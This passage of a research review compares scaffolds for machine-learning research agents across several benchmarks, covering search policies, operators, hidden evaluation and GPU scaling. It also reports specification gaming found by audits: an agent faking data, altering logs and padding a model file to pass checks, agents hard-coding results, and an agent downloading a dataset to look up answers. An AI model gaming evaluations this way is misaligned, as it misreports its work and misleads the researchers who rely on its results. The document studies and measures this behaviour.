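The MLE-Dojo results are harder to dismiss, because the differences are large and there are nearly three times as many tasks. Most of the reversal comes from how often each model produced a valid submission. The 14B model did so on 27.4% of tasks in MLE-Agent and 74.2% in AIDE, while the 30B model's rate fell from 71.0% to 59.7%. Assuming invalid submissions count as zero, the average score per valid submission was higher in AIDE for both models (51 against 35 for the 14B model, and 44 against 41 for the 30B model). AIDE's valid solutions were therefore at least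 as good with either model, and the 30B model scored lower overall in AIDE because it produced fewer of them.

The budgets also differed, with MLE-Agent limited to 15 steps and 12 hours while AIDE had 24 hours. MLE-Agent's limits may have hurt the 14B model if it needed many attempts to get a program running. Zhou and colleagues did not test MLE-Agent with a larger budget, so the cause is unknown.

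### DeltaML-Bench

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) reports the most detailed scaffold swap on research code. Each of its 48 tasks starts from a research paper published after January 2024. The agent receives the paper, its code, the dataset and the published result, and must beat that result. The code is left as published, with missing packages and other faults. Human workers checked only that they could install each repository within about 20 minutes and start its training on a single GPU.

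A run counts as a success if it improves on the published result at all. The size of the improvement is

$$S = \frac{M_{\text{agent}} - M_{\text{baseline}}}{M_{\text{baseline}}} \times 100$$

where $M$ is the paper's own measure, such as accuracy. The sign is reversed for measures of error, and results below the baseline score zero. This formula gives some tasks much more weight than others. An agent can improve an accuracy of 93.94% by at most 6.5%, but it can nearly double an accuracy of 50%. In each configuration, the five tasks with the highest scores supplied between 58% and 98% of the total improvement, so the success rate is the better guide to typical performance.

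Moukpe and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in two scaffolds, Modular and ARG. Modular comes from RE-Bench, a 2024 set of research engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It passes a shared history through separate modules that build the prompt, call the model, check or choose among its answers, and carry out the chosen action. ARG, named after the Algorithmic Research Group, where Moukpe and colleagues work, searches over a tree of solutions. It can follow several promising branches at once, return to earlier ones, and have the model analyse a failure before trying to repair it. Each task had 24 hours in total, split into either four six-hour runs or two 12-hour runs.

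| | Claude, Modular | Claude, ARG | GPT-5, Modular | GPT-5, ARG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four runs of up to 6 hours** | | | | |
| Success rate | 24.5% | 30.2% | 9.4% | 33.9% |
| Average improvement | 3.2% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| Flagged for specification gaming | 33.3% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Tokens per run (millions) | 1.1 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| Hours used per run | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| **Two runs of up to 12 hours** | | | | |
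| Success rate | 22.9% | 19.8% | 15.6% | 49.0% |
| Flagged for specification gaming | 47.9% | 0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Tokens per run (millions) | 1.2 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| Hours used per run | 1.6 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

At six hours, GPT-5 succeeded in 65 of 192 runs with ARG, up from 18 with Modular. Its success rate rose in every research field the tasks cover, including from 6.2% to 40.6% in time series and from 6.5% to 23.9% in computer vision.

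Claude's gain was smaller and varied much more by task type. Its success rate rose from 25.0% to 52.8% on tabular and similar tasks, fell slightly on computer vision and time series, and stayed the same on graphs and molecules. With 12-hour runs, Claude did slightly worse in ARG than in Modular, by three successes out of 96 runs.

These Claude runs in ARG lasted 0.8 hours on average, less than half as long as the runs with a six-hour limit, so they do not show that Claude makes poor use of long runs. Moukpe and colleagues do not establish why the runs ended early. GPT-5's runs got longer and its success rate rose, but it had two attempts per task instead of four, and the share of tasks on which it succeeded at least once fell from 62.5% to 56.2%.

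### Whether ARG won through extra computation

Claude used about eight times as many tokens in ARG, so the extra computation could explain ARG's advantage at six hours. GPT-5 used slightly fewer tokens in ARG than in Modular and finished sooner, which makes this explanation much less likely.

GPT-5's averages, however, combine two very different groups of runs. In the per-task results, which are in alphabetical order, its nominally six-hour runs in ARG lasted between 0.5 and 0.8 hours on each of the first 24 tasks and at least three hours on each of the other 24. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain such a clean split. The settings probably differed between the two halves, since Moukpe and colleagues mention iteration limits between 25 and 500 and timeouts that varied by task.

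The break makes a useful comparison possible:

| GPT-5, runs of up to 6 hours | Tokens, Modular | Tokens, ARG | Success, Modular | Success, ARG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 tasks | 10.2 million | 1.8 million | 17.7% | 35.4% |
| Other 24 tasks | 12.2 million | 18.8 million | 1.0% | 32.3% |

On the first 24 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded twice as often in ARG as in Modular with less than a fifth of the tokens, so more computation cannot explain that part of the gain. It may have contributed on the other 24 tasks, where ARG used about 50% more tokens than Modular.

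We can't tell from this experiment which feature of ARG helped, because ARG and Modular differ in search, memory and failure handling, and Moukpe and colleagues did not remove these features one at a time. They also built ARG themselves, while Modular is an older scaffold from another organisation. Developers know their own agent's settings best and tend to fix its problems first, even if they don't mean to favour it. The gap is therefore evidence about ARG and this version of Modular, and may overstate what tree search adds to a well-prepared simple loop.

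### Specification gaming in Modular and ARG

Specification gaming means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. In METR's RE-Bench tests, some agents had already changed the files containing the correct answers. To look for such behaviour, Moukpe and colleagues scanned the submitted code for hard-coded results, checked for saved models and plausible training logs, and had a language model read the full record of each run.

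This audit flagged 140 of the 576 runs in Modular and none of the 576 in ARG, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Claude accounted for 110 of the flagged runs.

One of Claude's runs in Modular shows how gaming can begin. The task was to predict a property of molecules with a network called NeuralWalker and get the average error below 0.065. Claude spent more than four hours on missing packages, data format errors and training runs that exceeded the time limit. Eventually PyTorch, the library the code depended on, would no longer load. Claude then wrote a program that generated fake data, with target values scattered around 0.065. The program also inflated its count of training batches, altered a recorded loss and padded the saved model with random numbers so the file would be large enough to pass the checks. The reported error was 0.0264, apparently 59% better than the paper's,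 and the run failed the audit.

Moukpe and colleagues sorted 45 flagged runs by method of gaming, with some runs in more than one group. In 23 the agent had replaced the real data with invented data, in 15 it had swapped the required model for a much simpler one, and in 12 it had written the result directly into the program. Repeated technical failures came before the gaming in 89% of cases. ARG may reduce gaming because it can abandon a broken branch and return to a program that worked, whereas a model in a single continuous run may keep simplifying until none of the real task is left. This explanation is an untested guess.

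Time pressure is a weaker explanation. Moukpe and colleagues report that gaming tended to start after an agent had used 60% of its budget. Claude's runs in Modular with a 12-hour budget lasted only 1.6 hours on average, and nearly half of them were flagged. If the budget is measured in hours, gaming cannot have started that late in most of the flagged runs.

The audit was imperfect, so its count of zero for ARG may be too low. One task asks for summaries of news articles and scores them with ROUGE-L, which compares their wording with that of a reference summary. The published result was 27.4 out of 100. One of GPT-5's four six-hour runs in Modular succeeded, and the average improvement over the four was 66.241%. If the other three showed no improvement, the successful run beat the published result by 265%, reaching a perfect ROUGE-L of 100. That would require every summary to match its reference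 word for word, so the program almost certainly had access to the references or the scoring was faulty. The audit flagged none of the four runs.

The averages on this task were also high in ARG, at about 45 to 58 depending on the model and the time limit. These runs may have been genuine, but they are worth rechecking. Moukpe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the audit misses gaming or flags legitimate work.

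Gaming also affects the comparison of success rates, because some flagged runs count as successes. On a task about detecting faults in industrial products, the audit flagged all four of Claude's six-hour runs in Modular. All four nevertheless appear as successes, with an average improvement of zero. There are no published success rates without the flagged runs, but the per-task figures set limits on them. If three of four runs succeeded on a task and two were flagged, for instance, at least one run and at most two were both. Adding up these limits over the 48 tasks gives:

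| Success rate in Modular | Published | Without flagged runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, 6 hours | 24.5% | 13.5% to 22.4% |
| Claude, 12 hours | 22.9% | 9.4% to 21.9% |
| GPT-5, 6 hours | 9.4% | 7.3% to 9.4% |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 15.6% | 14.6% to 15.6% |

Claude may therefore not do worse in ARG than in Modular at 12 hours. Its 19.8% success rate in ARG falls within the range for its honest success rate in Modular, and could be as much as ten points higher than that rate. Its average improvement is also higher in ARG, at 5.4% against 1.8% in Modular. At six hours, excluding the flagged runs increases ARG's advantage for Claude from 6 points to between 8 and 17.

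The ranking of the two models is also less clear than the published rates suggest. By those rates, Claude leads GPT-5 in Modular and GPT-5 leads Claude in ARG, under both time limits. At six hours, Claude's lead in Modular holds without the flagged runs, but GPT-5's lead in ARG is only 65 successes to 58. At 12 hours, GPT-5 has a large lead in ARG, 47 successes to 19, but Claude's lead in Modular might vanish without the flagged runs. It is much more certain that GPT-5 gains more from ARG than Claude does. Testing with one scaffold would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the gap between the models, even if it ranked them correctly.

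### PaperBench in 2025 and 2026

On OpenAI's PaperBench, by contrast, a scaffold swap barely changed the average score. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference without seeing the original code. The agent writes a code repository with a script that runs all the experiments, and the graders run this script on a fresh machine. A language model then checks the outcome against a detailed list of 8,316 requirements, which the papers' authors helped to write. Each requirement concerns whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. The score is the weighted share of requirements met.

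The best agent in the 2025 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, scored 21.0%. That model is long out of date, but the benchmark's two scaffolds, BasicAgent and IterativeAgent, are still in use. IterativeAgent makes the model interact with its environment for longer.

In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both scaffolds with two newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5. They also ran their own scaffold, AiScientist, in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialist agents that keep their plans, code and results in shared files. Each run had 24 hours and one GPU.

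| | Gemini 3 Flash | Cost per paper | GLM-5 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | 19.3% | $6.25 | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| IterativeAgent | 20.6% | $27.44 | 22.4% | $54.90 |
| AiScientist | 30.5% | $15.67 | 33.7% | $12.20 |

On PaperBench, IterativeAgent cost four times as much as BasicAgent with Gemini and eleven times as much with GLM-5, for almost the same average score. Making a model work longer is not enough by itself to raise the average score much, at least on this benchmark and with these models. MLE-bench left open whether AIDE did best mainly because it kept working after other agents stopped. The PaperBench result counts somewhat against that explanation, although reproducing a paper is a different task, with no single validation score to guide each new attempt.

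The two scaffolds' averages are nearly tied, but their scores on individual papers can differ widely. On a paper about pruning language models, Gemini scored 24.5% in BasicAgent and 3.1% in IterativeAgent. On another about simulation-based statistics, it scored 20.9% in BasicAgent and 45.1% in IterativeAgent. IterativeAgent was ahead on 12 of the 20 papers with each model. Some of these differences probably reflect real strengths of the scaffolds, but chance may account for many of them. Grading one pass through the 20 papers costs about $832, and Chen and colleagues note that this limits how often they can repeat the test.

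GLM-5 scores about two to three points higher than Gemini in all three scaffolds. AiScientist improves on the better of the two older scaffolds by similar amounts for both models, 9.9 points for Gemini and 11.2 for GLM-5. The scaffold therefore has a large effect on PaperBench scores, but unlike on DeltaML-Bench, that effect depends little on the model. As with ARG, the scaffold with the large advantage was tested by its own developers.

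On MLE-bench Lite, the same two models fit this pattern less well. Chen and colleagues compared AiScientist with AIDE and two newer scaffolds. Gemini and GLM-5 both reached a medal rate of 81.8% in AiScientist, but in the best of the other scaffolds, Gemini reached 77.3% and GLM-5 reached 65.2%. AiScientist eliminated this 12-point gap between the models, although it had left their difference on PaperBench almost unchanged.

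## Experiments that change one part of a scaffold

Researchers who swap whole scaffolds cannot tell which feature causes the gap in scores. Between July 2025 and March 2026, overlapping groups of researchers at Meta published three studies that change one part of a scaffold and keep the rest the same. The amount of computation and the way the scaffold scores its own programs had the largest effects. Replacing a simple search rule with a more sophisticated one made little difference.

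### Search policy and operators

Toledo and colleagues treat a scaffold as a search algorithm. Its search policy has one rule for choosing the program or programs to work on next and another for choosing the operator to apply to them. The policy is ordinary code, while a language model carries out nearly all the operators, so a researcher can replace either the policy or the operators and keep the other. AIDE combines a greedy policy with three operators carried out by a language model (draft, debug and improve) and a hand-written memory operator that summarises earlier attempts.

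Toledo and colleagues built a software environment called AIRA-dojo so that they could swap a scaffold's parts freely. They ran their agents on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, with 24 hours and one H200 (a high-end data-centre GPU) per attempt. The base model was DeepSeek-R1 in most experiments and OpenAI's o3 in some. They compared three search policies.

The greedy policy is AIDE's rule of building on the program with the best validation score.

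Monte Carlo tree search sometimes returns to weaker branches in case they lead somewhere better. It starts at the root of the tree and moves down, at each level choosing the branch $v$ with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(v) = Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)+\varepsilon}}$$

where $Q(v)$ is the average score of the programs in that branch, $N(v)$ is the number of visits to it, $N(u)$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The second term is large for branches with few visits, and the constant $c$ sets how much that counts. Suppose a parent has 10 visits, branch A has 6 visits and an average of 0.80, and branch B has 3 visits and an average of 0.70. With $c = 0.25$, A gets 0.95 and B gets 0.92, so the search continues in A. With $c = 0.75$, A gets 1.26 and B gets 1.36, so it tries B. At the end of the chosen path, the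 agent writes five new programs, repairs the broken ones and updates the averages on the way back up.

The evolutionary policy keeps a fixed-size population of programs. It selects parents with probability proportional to their scores, then either improves one parent or combines two (crossover). The new programs replace the weakest members.

### Why better search added little to AIDE

When Toledo and colleagues used AIDE's operators in Monte Carlo tree search, the medal rate barely changed, whether the exploration constant $c$ was 0, 0.25 or 0.75. The evolutionary policy didn't improve it either. AIDE's memory also seemed to contribute nothing, since the agent scored almost the same without it.

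Toledo and colleagues conclude that the operators were the bottleneck. One plausible reason is that AIDE's improve operator makes only one change at a time. Going back to a weaker branch helps only if the operator can turn that branch into something much better, which a single small change rarely does. However, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, later wrote that evaluation noise confounds this result. If validation scores often rank the wrong program first, a sophisticated search policy has little reliable information to use.

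Toledo and colleagues then wrote new operators, which they call the AIRA operators. These differ from AIDE's in three main ways:

- The prompt asks for simple solutions first and more complex ones later.
- When the model drafts or improves a program, it sees only that program's siblings (other versions with the same parent). When it repairs one, it sees the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that it does not undo and redo the same fix.
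- The prompt encourages the model to reason at length before it answers.

With DeepSeek-R1 and a greedy policy, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching from greedy to Monte Carlo tree search raised it further, to 47%. A later test of the greedy agent with o3 had a standard error of 1.5 points, using 20 seeds on the same 22 competitions. If the errors with DeepSeek-R1 were similar, the 5.7-point gain from the operators is probably real, but the 1.5-point gain from the search policy could easily be chance.

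The paper's headline result is a rise from 39.6% to 47.7%. That comparison isolates the scaffold's effect less well, because 47.7% seems to be a result with o3. Toledo and colleagues report it as their o3 agent's score before they raised the model's reasoning effort and improved the infrastructure, which together brought the score to 55.0%. Even the gain from the operators involved some extra computation, since the AIRA operators made the model write about twice as many tokens.

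The environment had a larger effect than the operators or the search policy. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.2% of attempts in the original MLE-bench runs and in 45.9% inside AIRA-dojo. Part of this gain must come from software that manages files, packages and crashes more reliably, but AIRA-dojo also ran on a much faster GPU, and no experiment separates the two effects. The model also affected scores, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring six points below o1-preview in the same environment and scaffold.

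The ranking of the agents also depends on how long they run. After three hours, the scores of the greedy and tree-search agents with AIRA operators were clearly different. After ten hours all agents scored about the same, and after 19 hours their scores diverged again. Toledo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 90 hours and ten runs per competition. AIDE levelled off early. The tree-search agent got worse after about 50 hours, while the greedy agent reached about 53% before also declining.

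### Choosing the wrong final program

More search can lower the test score because of the validation-test gap. Validation scores depend partly on luck, so an agent that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky one. A longer search gives it more scores to pick from, which makes this more likely. If 100 programs are equally good and their validation scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.002, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.005 better than it is. In Toledo and colleagues' runs of AIDE, validation scores kept rising over 24 hours while the medal rate on the test data flattened and fell slightly.

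To measure the cost, Toledo and colleagues gave the agents information that they would not normally have. First they left the search unchanged but submitted the program with the best test score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. Then they also let the test score guide the search itself:

| Agent | Gain when the test score guides both the search and the final choice |
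|---|---|
| AIRA operators, Monte Carlo tree search | 9.4 points |
| AIRA operators, evolutionary | 12.4 points |
| AIRA operators, greedy | 15.0 points |
| AIDE (greedy) | 16.6 points |

The better final choice alone produced the whole gain for the tree-search and evolutionary agents, and more than 60% of it for the two greedy agents. The difference makes sense because a greedy agent builds on whichever program has the top score. If that score is a fluke, the agent spends the next hours on the wrong program, while the tree-search and evolutionary agents spread their effort over several.

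The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better selection rule could achieve. The best test score among a hundred programs is also partly due to luck on the test data, which no rule can predict without seeing that data. Still, much of the gain was available among the three programs with the best validation scores. When Toledo and colleagues counted whichever of the three did best on the test data, the medal rate rose by about ten points, because the agents had often found a medal-winning program but ranked it second or third.

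### Diversity of first ideas

Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested whether agents do better when their first ideas differ more. They collected 11,000 runs on the full MLE-bench, using six models in the greedy and tree-search versions of AIRA. The runs contained about 1.2 million programs and took 264,000 GPU-hours.

They measured diversity by the kind of machine learning model that each of an agent's first drafts (five at most per competition) set out to train, such as a convolutional network or decision trees. If $p_i$ is the share of drafts that use kind $i$, the diversity is the Shannon entropy

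$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An agent that always picks the same kind of model has an entropy of 0, one that uses eight kinds equally often has an entropy of 3, and one that uses 16 equally often has an entropy of 4. The scaffold affects which kinds an agent picks. With o3 as the base model, 70% of AIDE's first drafts on MLE-bench Lite used either boosted decision trees or convolutional networks, while the greedy AIRA agent's four most common kinds made up 68% of its first drafts.

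Across runs of the whole benchmark, entropy had a correlation of 0.57 with medal rate, 0.66 with percentile rank, and 0.72 with a score scaled between the worst and best human results. Entropy therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in medal rate.

This does not show that diversity causes medals, because the points form two clusters. o3 and OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, are high on both measures, and Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM are low on both. Stronger models may know more methods and also write better code. The entropy also pools the drafts from all 75 competitions, so an agent that always uses networks for images and trees for tables counts as somewhat diverse even if it never tries a second idea on any task. Counting within each competition avoids this problem, and the stronger models were still more diverse, with an average of 3.5 different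 kinds in their first drafts compared with 2.8 for the weaker models.

To test whether the diversity of ideas affects scores, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the prompts of the two AIRA agents with DeepSeek-R1. The normal prompts direct the model to a different aspect of the solution each time, vary the requested complexity and include the model's other first drafts. The low-diversity prompts dropped the first two features and included the other drafts with an instruction to propose similar ideas. The medal rate on MLE-bench Lite fell from 45.5% to 38.6% for the greedy agent and from 47.0% to 38.6% for the tree-search agent.

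About half of that drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to train a language model called T5 and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried simpler methods that worked. Diversity helped there because the agents had other methods to try when the model could not implement one, so a model that is better at programming would need less diversity.

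In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed all three diversity features from the greedy agent without asking for similar ideas. The medal rate stayed at 45%, and it ranged only from 44% to 46% when they varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Asking for similar ideas hurts performance, but the ordinary diversity prompts had no measurable benefit. The AIRA operators' advantage over AIDE's therefore probably came from longer reasoning, the memory for repairs or other wording in the prompts.

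Results from other tasks conflict. The October 2025 version of *FML-bench*, with eight machine learning research problems, found that agents whose attempts were more diverse improved more on several tasks. The May 2026 version, with 18 tasks and six agents, found no significant link between diversity and the final result. Agents that settled on a good solution early and explored in a consistent direction did better.

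### How AIRA2 works

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2 to remove three limits that they saw in the earlier scaffolds: too few experiments per day, unreliable validation scores and operators that get only one reply from the model. The main version uses Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight H200 GPUs, each assigned to one worker. A central program keeps the population of solutions, and each worker goes through the following cycle:

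1. The central program draws a parent from the population, or two parents in 15% of cases.
2. A free worker receives the parent and starts a ReAct loop. The model can look at the data, run small experiments, read error messages and fix its code before it submits a new program.
3. The central program runs the submission in a separate container, scores it and adds it to the population.
4. The worker receives its next parent at once, without waiting for the others.

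The last step makes the system asynchronous. In a scaffold that runs one experiment at a time, a long training run blocks everything else. On the most compute-intensive competitions, such a scaffold may test one to 20 programs a day.

AIRA2 picks parent programs at random, weighted by rank rather than by score, because score scales differ between competitions. In a population of $N$ programs, the one with rank $r$ gets a weight of $(N - r + 1)^{1/T}$, with $T$ set to 0.2. This strongly favours good programs without making the search depend on a single one. In a population of ten, the best program is picked 45% of the time, the second best 27%, and the bottom five together 2%.

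The evaluation changed the most. In the earlier scaffolds, each program split the data in its own way and reported its own score, so two scores were not strictly comparable. Some scores were also wrong. In a competition about predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, one agent's program stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to use numeric labels. The function then returned an error of 0.0, the best possible score, for any predictions. A search that ranks programs by this score will keep a useless program as its best solution for the rest of the run.

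AIRA2 splits the labelled data once, before the search begins. The agent trains on 80%. The central program uses a hidden 10% to score programs during the search and another hidden 10% to choose the final one. The agent sees only its score, not the hidden labels. The drawbacks are that AIRA2 trains on a fifth less data than competing agents and that a person must prepare the splits for every task.

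Hiding the labels does not stop an agent from finding the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, where it beat the best recorded result on 11. When they checked the code by hand, they had concerns about five of those 11 results. In a task with questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a table of the correct answers.

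### Removing one part of AIRA2 at a time

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on the 30-competition subset of MLE-bench and then removed one part at a time. The figures are average percentile ranks:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system (eight GPUs) | 59.9 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 ± 3.4 | 76.5 |
| Single-turn operators in place of ReAct | 54.4 | 68.6 ± 3.6 | 73.7 |
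| No evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 ± 3.5 | 65.2 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 63.5 |
| No hidden evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 ± 4.2 | 56.3 |

If the versions were independent samples, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about five points. By that measure, the 15-point losses from using one GPU or dropping hidden evaluation are much larger than chance would explain. The 7.8-point difference for evolution is suggestive, and the 3.2-point difference for ReAct operators could be noise. This estimate is somewhat too cautious, because every version was tested on the same 30 competitions and much of the error comes from differences between competitions.

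The paper's text says hidden evaluation adds 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the scores with and without it in the results table differ by 15.0 and 19.7 points. The medal rates in the table are consistent with 90 runs for the full system and 101 for the version without hidden evaluation, so some competitions probably have an extra run. That may explain the discrepancy, because an average over runs would then differ from an average over competitions.

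Hidden evaluation seems to help mainly by preventing very bad results. Without it, AIRA2 won gold medals in 30.7% of runs after 24 hours, close to the full system's 32.2%, but its average percentile rank was 15 points lower, so its weaker runs must have ended much further down the leaderboard. Programs with falsely perfect scores would produce this pattern.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also conclude that noisy and inconsistent scoring caused the decline previously found in agents that search for too long. The usual explanation was overfitting, in which a search gradually adapts its programs to the quirks of the validation data. If that were the cause, AIRA2 should also decline when it picks its final program by the same hidden scores that guided the search. It kept improving, and using the second hidden set for the final choice made hardly any difference. The evidence supports their conclusion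 for runs of up to 72 hours, but the experiment changed the data splits, the scoring code and the agent's access to labels together, so it cannot show which of these caused the improvement.

The benefit of ReAct operators over single-turn operators shrank from 5.5 points after three hours to 2.3 points after 72 hours. A single-turn operator cannot fix its own error, but the next operator can read the error message and try again, so with enough time the evolutionary search makes up most of the difference.

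### Hardware and design

Part of AIRA2's advantage comes from more computation. With eight GPUs, it gets eight times as many GPU-hours per day as with one and can call the language model about eight times as often. At an equal budget of 24 GPU-hours, one GPU running for 24 hours reached a percentile rank of 56.8, and eight GPUs running for three hours reached 59.9. Of the 15 points between one and eight GPUs, about three therefore come from working in parallel and about 12 from the extra computation. The advantage of parallel work grows with the budget, reaching 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours, perhaps because a larger set of early programs gives the search more to build on.

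The returns from adding GPUs diminish quickly. Going from one GPU to four added 14.4 points after 24 hours, and going from four to eight added 0.6. After 72 hours, the version with four GPUs scored slightly higher than the version with eight.

The benefit of extra hardware also depends on the scaffold's design. In the version without evolution, eight workers wrote programs from scratch, without seeing each other's work or their own earlier attempts, and the system submitted the best result. It reached 64.0 after 24 hours and then almost stopped improving. One GPU with evolution took 72 hours to reach nearly the same level, 63.5, so without shared results the extra GPUs mostly saved time.

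AIRA2 on one GPU has a percentile rank 17.3 points higher than AIRA-dojo's 39.5 on equal hardware, but the difference probably reflects a newer model as well as a new scaffold. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list Gemini 3.0 as the base model for both agents, but their AIRA-dojo figures almost certainly come from o3. They give AIRA-dojo's rates as 25.8% for any medal, 20.5% for silver or better and 8.8% for gold. Averaging Toledo and colleagues' o3 results over the same 30 competitions gives exactly these three numbers.

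Changing only the model can make a large difference. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 in the full AIRA2, its percentile rank after 24 hours rose from 71.8 to 81.5.

A fairer comparison is with other scaffolds that, according to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, used Gemini 3.0 and one GPU. On one GPU, AIRA2 scored 56.8, above PiEvolve (54.1) but below MARS (60.4), MLEvolve (64.1) and FM-Agent 2.0 (69.6). AIRA2 trains on less data than these scaffolds and was designed for many GPUs, but these results are no evidence that its design is better than theirs on equal hardware.

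### The features in order of effect

Medal rates allow a rough ranking across the studies, although the tasks and models differ. Each row gives the gain after 24 hours from having the feature:

| Feature | Tested in | Gain in medal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs in place of one | AIRA2, 30 competitions | 16.7 |
| Evolution in place of separate attempts | AIRA2, 30 competitions | 11.9 |
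| Hidden evaluation | AIRA2, 30 competitions | 11.3 |
| AIRA-dojo environment, including a faster GPU | AIDE, 22 competitions | 10.7 |
| AIRA operators in place of AIDE's | Greedy agent, 22 competitions | 5.7 |
| ReAct operators in place of single-turn ones | AIRA2, 30 competitions | 5.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search in place of greedy | AIRA operators, 22 competitions | about 1.5 |
| Diversity prompts | Greedy agent, 22 competitions | about 0 |
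| AIDE's memory | AIDE, 22 competitions | about 0 |

The order depends partly on the measure. Hidden evaluation ties for first place in percentile rank but comes third in medal rate, which treats all failed runs the same. The effects of evolution and Monte Carlo tree search are compatible because the two experiments had different starting points. Building on earlier programs is much better than starting afresh each time, but among scaffolds that do build on them, the exact rule for choosing which program to build on matters little.

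These gains cannot simply be added together. Removing seven of AIRA2's GPUs lowered its percentile rank by 15.0 points, removing hidden evaluation by 15.0, removing evolution by 7.8 and removing ReAct operators by 3.2. Making all four changes at once would not necessarily lower it by the total of 41 points, because each experiment measures only what one part contributes when the others are present.

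The losses from removing two features one at a time can add up to more or less than the gain from having both. If a scaffold scores 50 with neither feature, 52 with either one alone and 70 with both, removing either feature from the full system lowers the score by 18 points. The two losses add up to 36, although the features together added only 20. If the score with either feature alone were 66 instead, each removal would lower the score by only 4 points and the losses would add up to 8, because either feature alone adds 16 of the 20 points.

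AIRA2 shows signs of both patterns. The gains from more GPUs and from evolution depend on each other. After 72 hours, the full system led the one-GPU version by 12.5 points, but removing evolution eliminated 10.8 of those points, so adding the two effects would count most of the same points twice. Similarly, extending runs from 24 to 72 hours added 4.2 points with hidden evaluation and none without it. By contrast, ReAct operators and longer running time partly substitute for each other.

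Measuring these dependencies properly would require testing all 16 combinations of the four features. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested five. At 90 runs of 72 hours per combination, testing all 16 would take about 467,000 GPU-hours.

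## Six search strategies with the same model and tools

Toledo and colleagues found that Monte Carlo tree search added little to a greedy scaffold, but they compared search policies only inside their own software. In *FML-bench* (May 2026), Qiran Zou, Hou Hei Lam and colleagues extended the comparison to agents from different developers. They gave six research agents the same base model (GPT-5.4), code editor and number of experiments, so the agents differed mainly in search strategy. The simplest agent nearly tied with the most elaborate one.

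### What the agents shared and what they kept

The benchmark has 18 research tasks from ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and continual learning (learning new things without forgetting old ones). Each task starts from published code with a working method, which the agent has to improve. In one task, the starting code trains an image network without labels, and a simple classifier built on that network reaches an accuracy of 0.756. The agent has to change the training to raise that accuracy.

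Each run has 100 steps, and each step works as follows:

1. The agent's own strategy picks a version of the code and describes a change in words.
2. The shared editor makes a single call to GPT-5.4, which turns the description into code. It can change only the files that the task lists as editable.
3. The shared software runs the experiment and shows the validation score in the same format to every agent.

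After the last step, the software takes the version with the best validation score and tests it once on hidden data. Only experiments count as steps, so an agent can call the model any number of times to plan or take notes.

Zou and colleagues kept the agents' search rules, prompts, memory and sets of actions, but removed the agents' original code editors and extras such as literature search and repeated runs within a step. They also had to rebuild Autoresearch, a greedy agent by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. The original is a set of written instructions for the coding agent Claude Code, so they turned its search rules into an ordinary program.

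### A near-tie at the top

Six agents, 18 tasks and three rounds make 324 runs. The score for a run is the normalized improvement

$$I = \max\left(0,\ \frac{x - x_0}{|b - w|}\right)$$

where $x$ is the agent's test result on the task's own measure, $x_0$ is the result of the starting code, and $b$ and $w$ are the best and worst results possible in theory. Three tasks have no worst possible result, so $x_0$ takes its place. Raising an accuracy from 0.756 to 0.825 gives 0.069. For measures of error, the sign of the numerator is reversed.

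| Agent | Search strategy | Average improvement | Standard error from rounds | Average without the privacy-attack task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a written journal of past experiments | 0.193 | 0.013 | 0.176 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the validation score rises | 0.192 | 0.010 | 0.169 |
| AIDE | Improves the best program or repairs a random broken one | 0.178 | 0.012 | 0.157 |
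| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations that exchange their best programs | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.158 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Lists ideas at the start and tests each one separately | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.140 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.010 | 0.139 |

The standard errors come from the published spread between rounds on each task. Chance could easily explain the order of the top three, since AI Scientist v2 leads AIDE by 0.015, with a standard error of 0.018. Its lead of 0.061 over AIRA is more than three times the standard error, so AI Scientist v2 is almost certainly better than AIRA on these 18 tasks.

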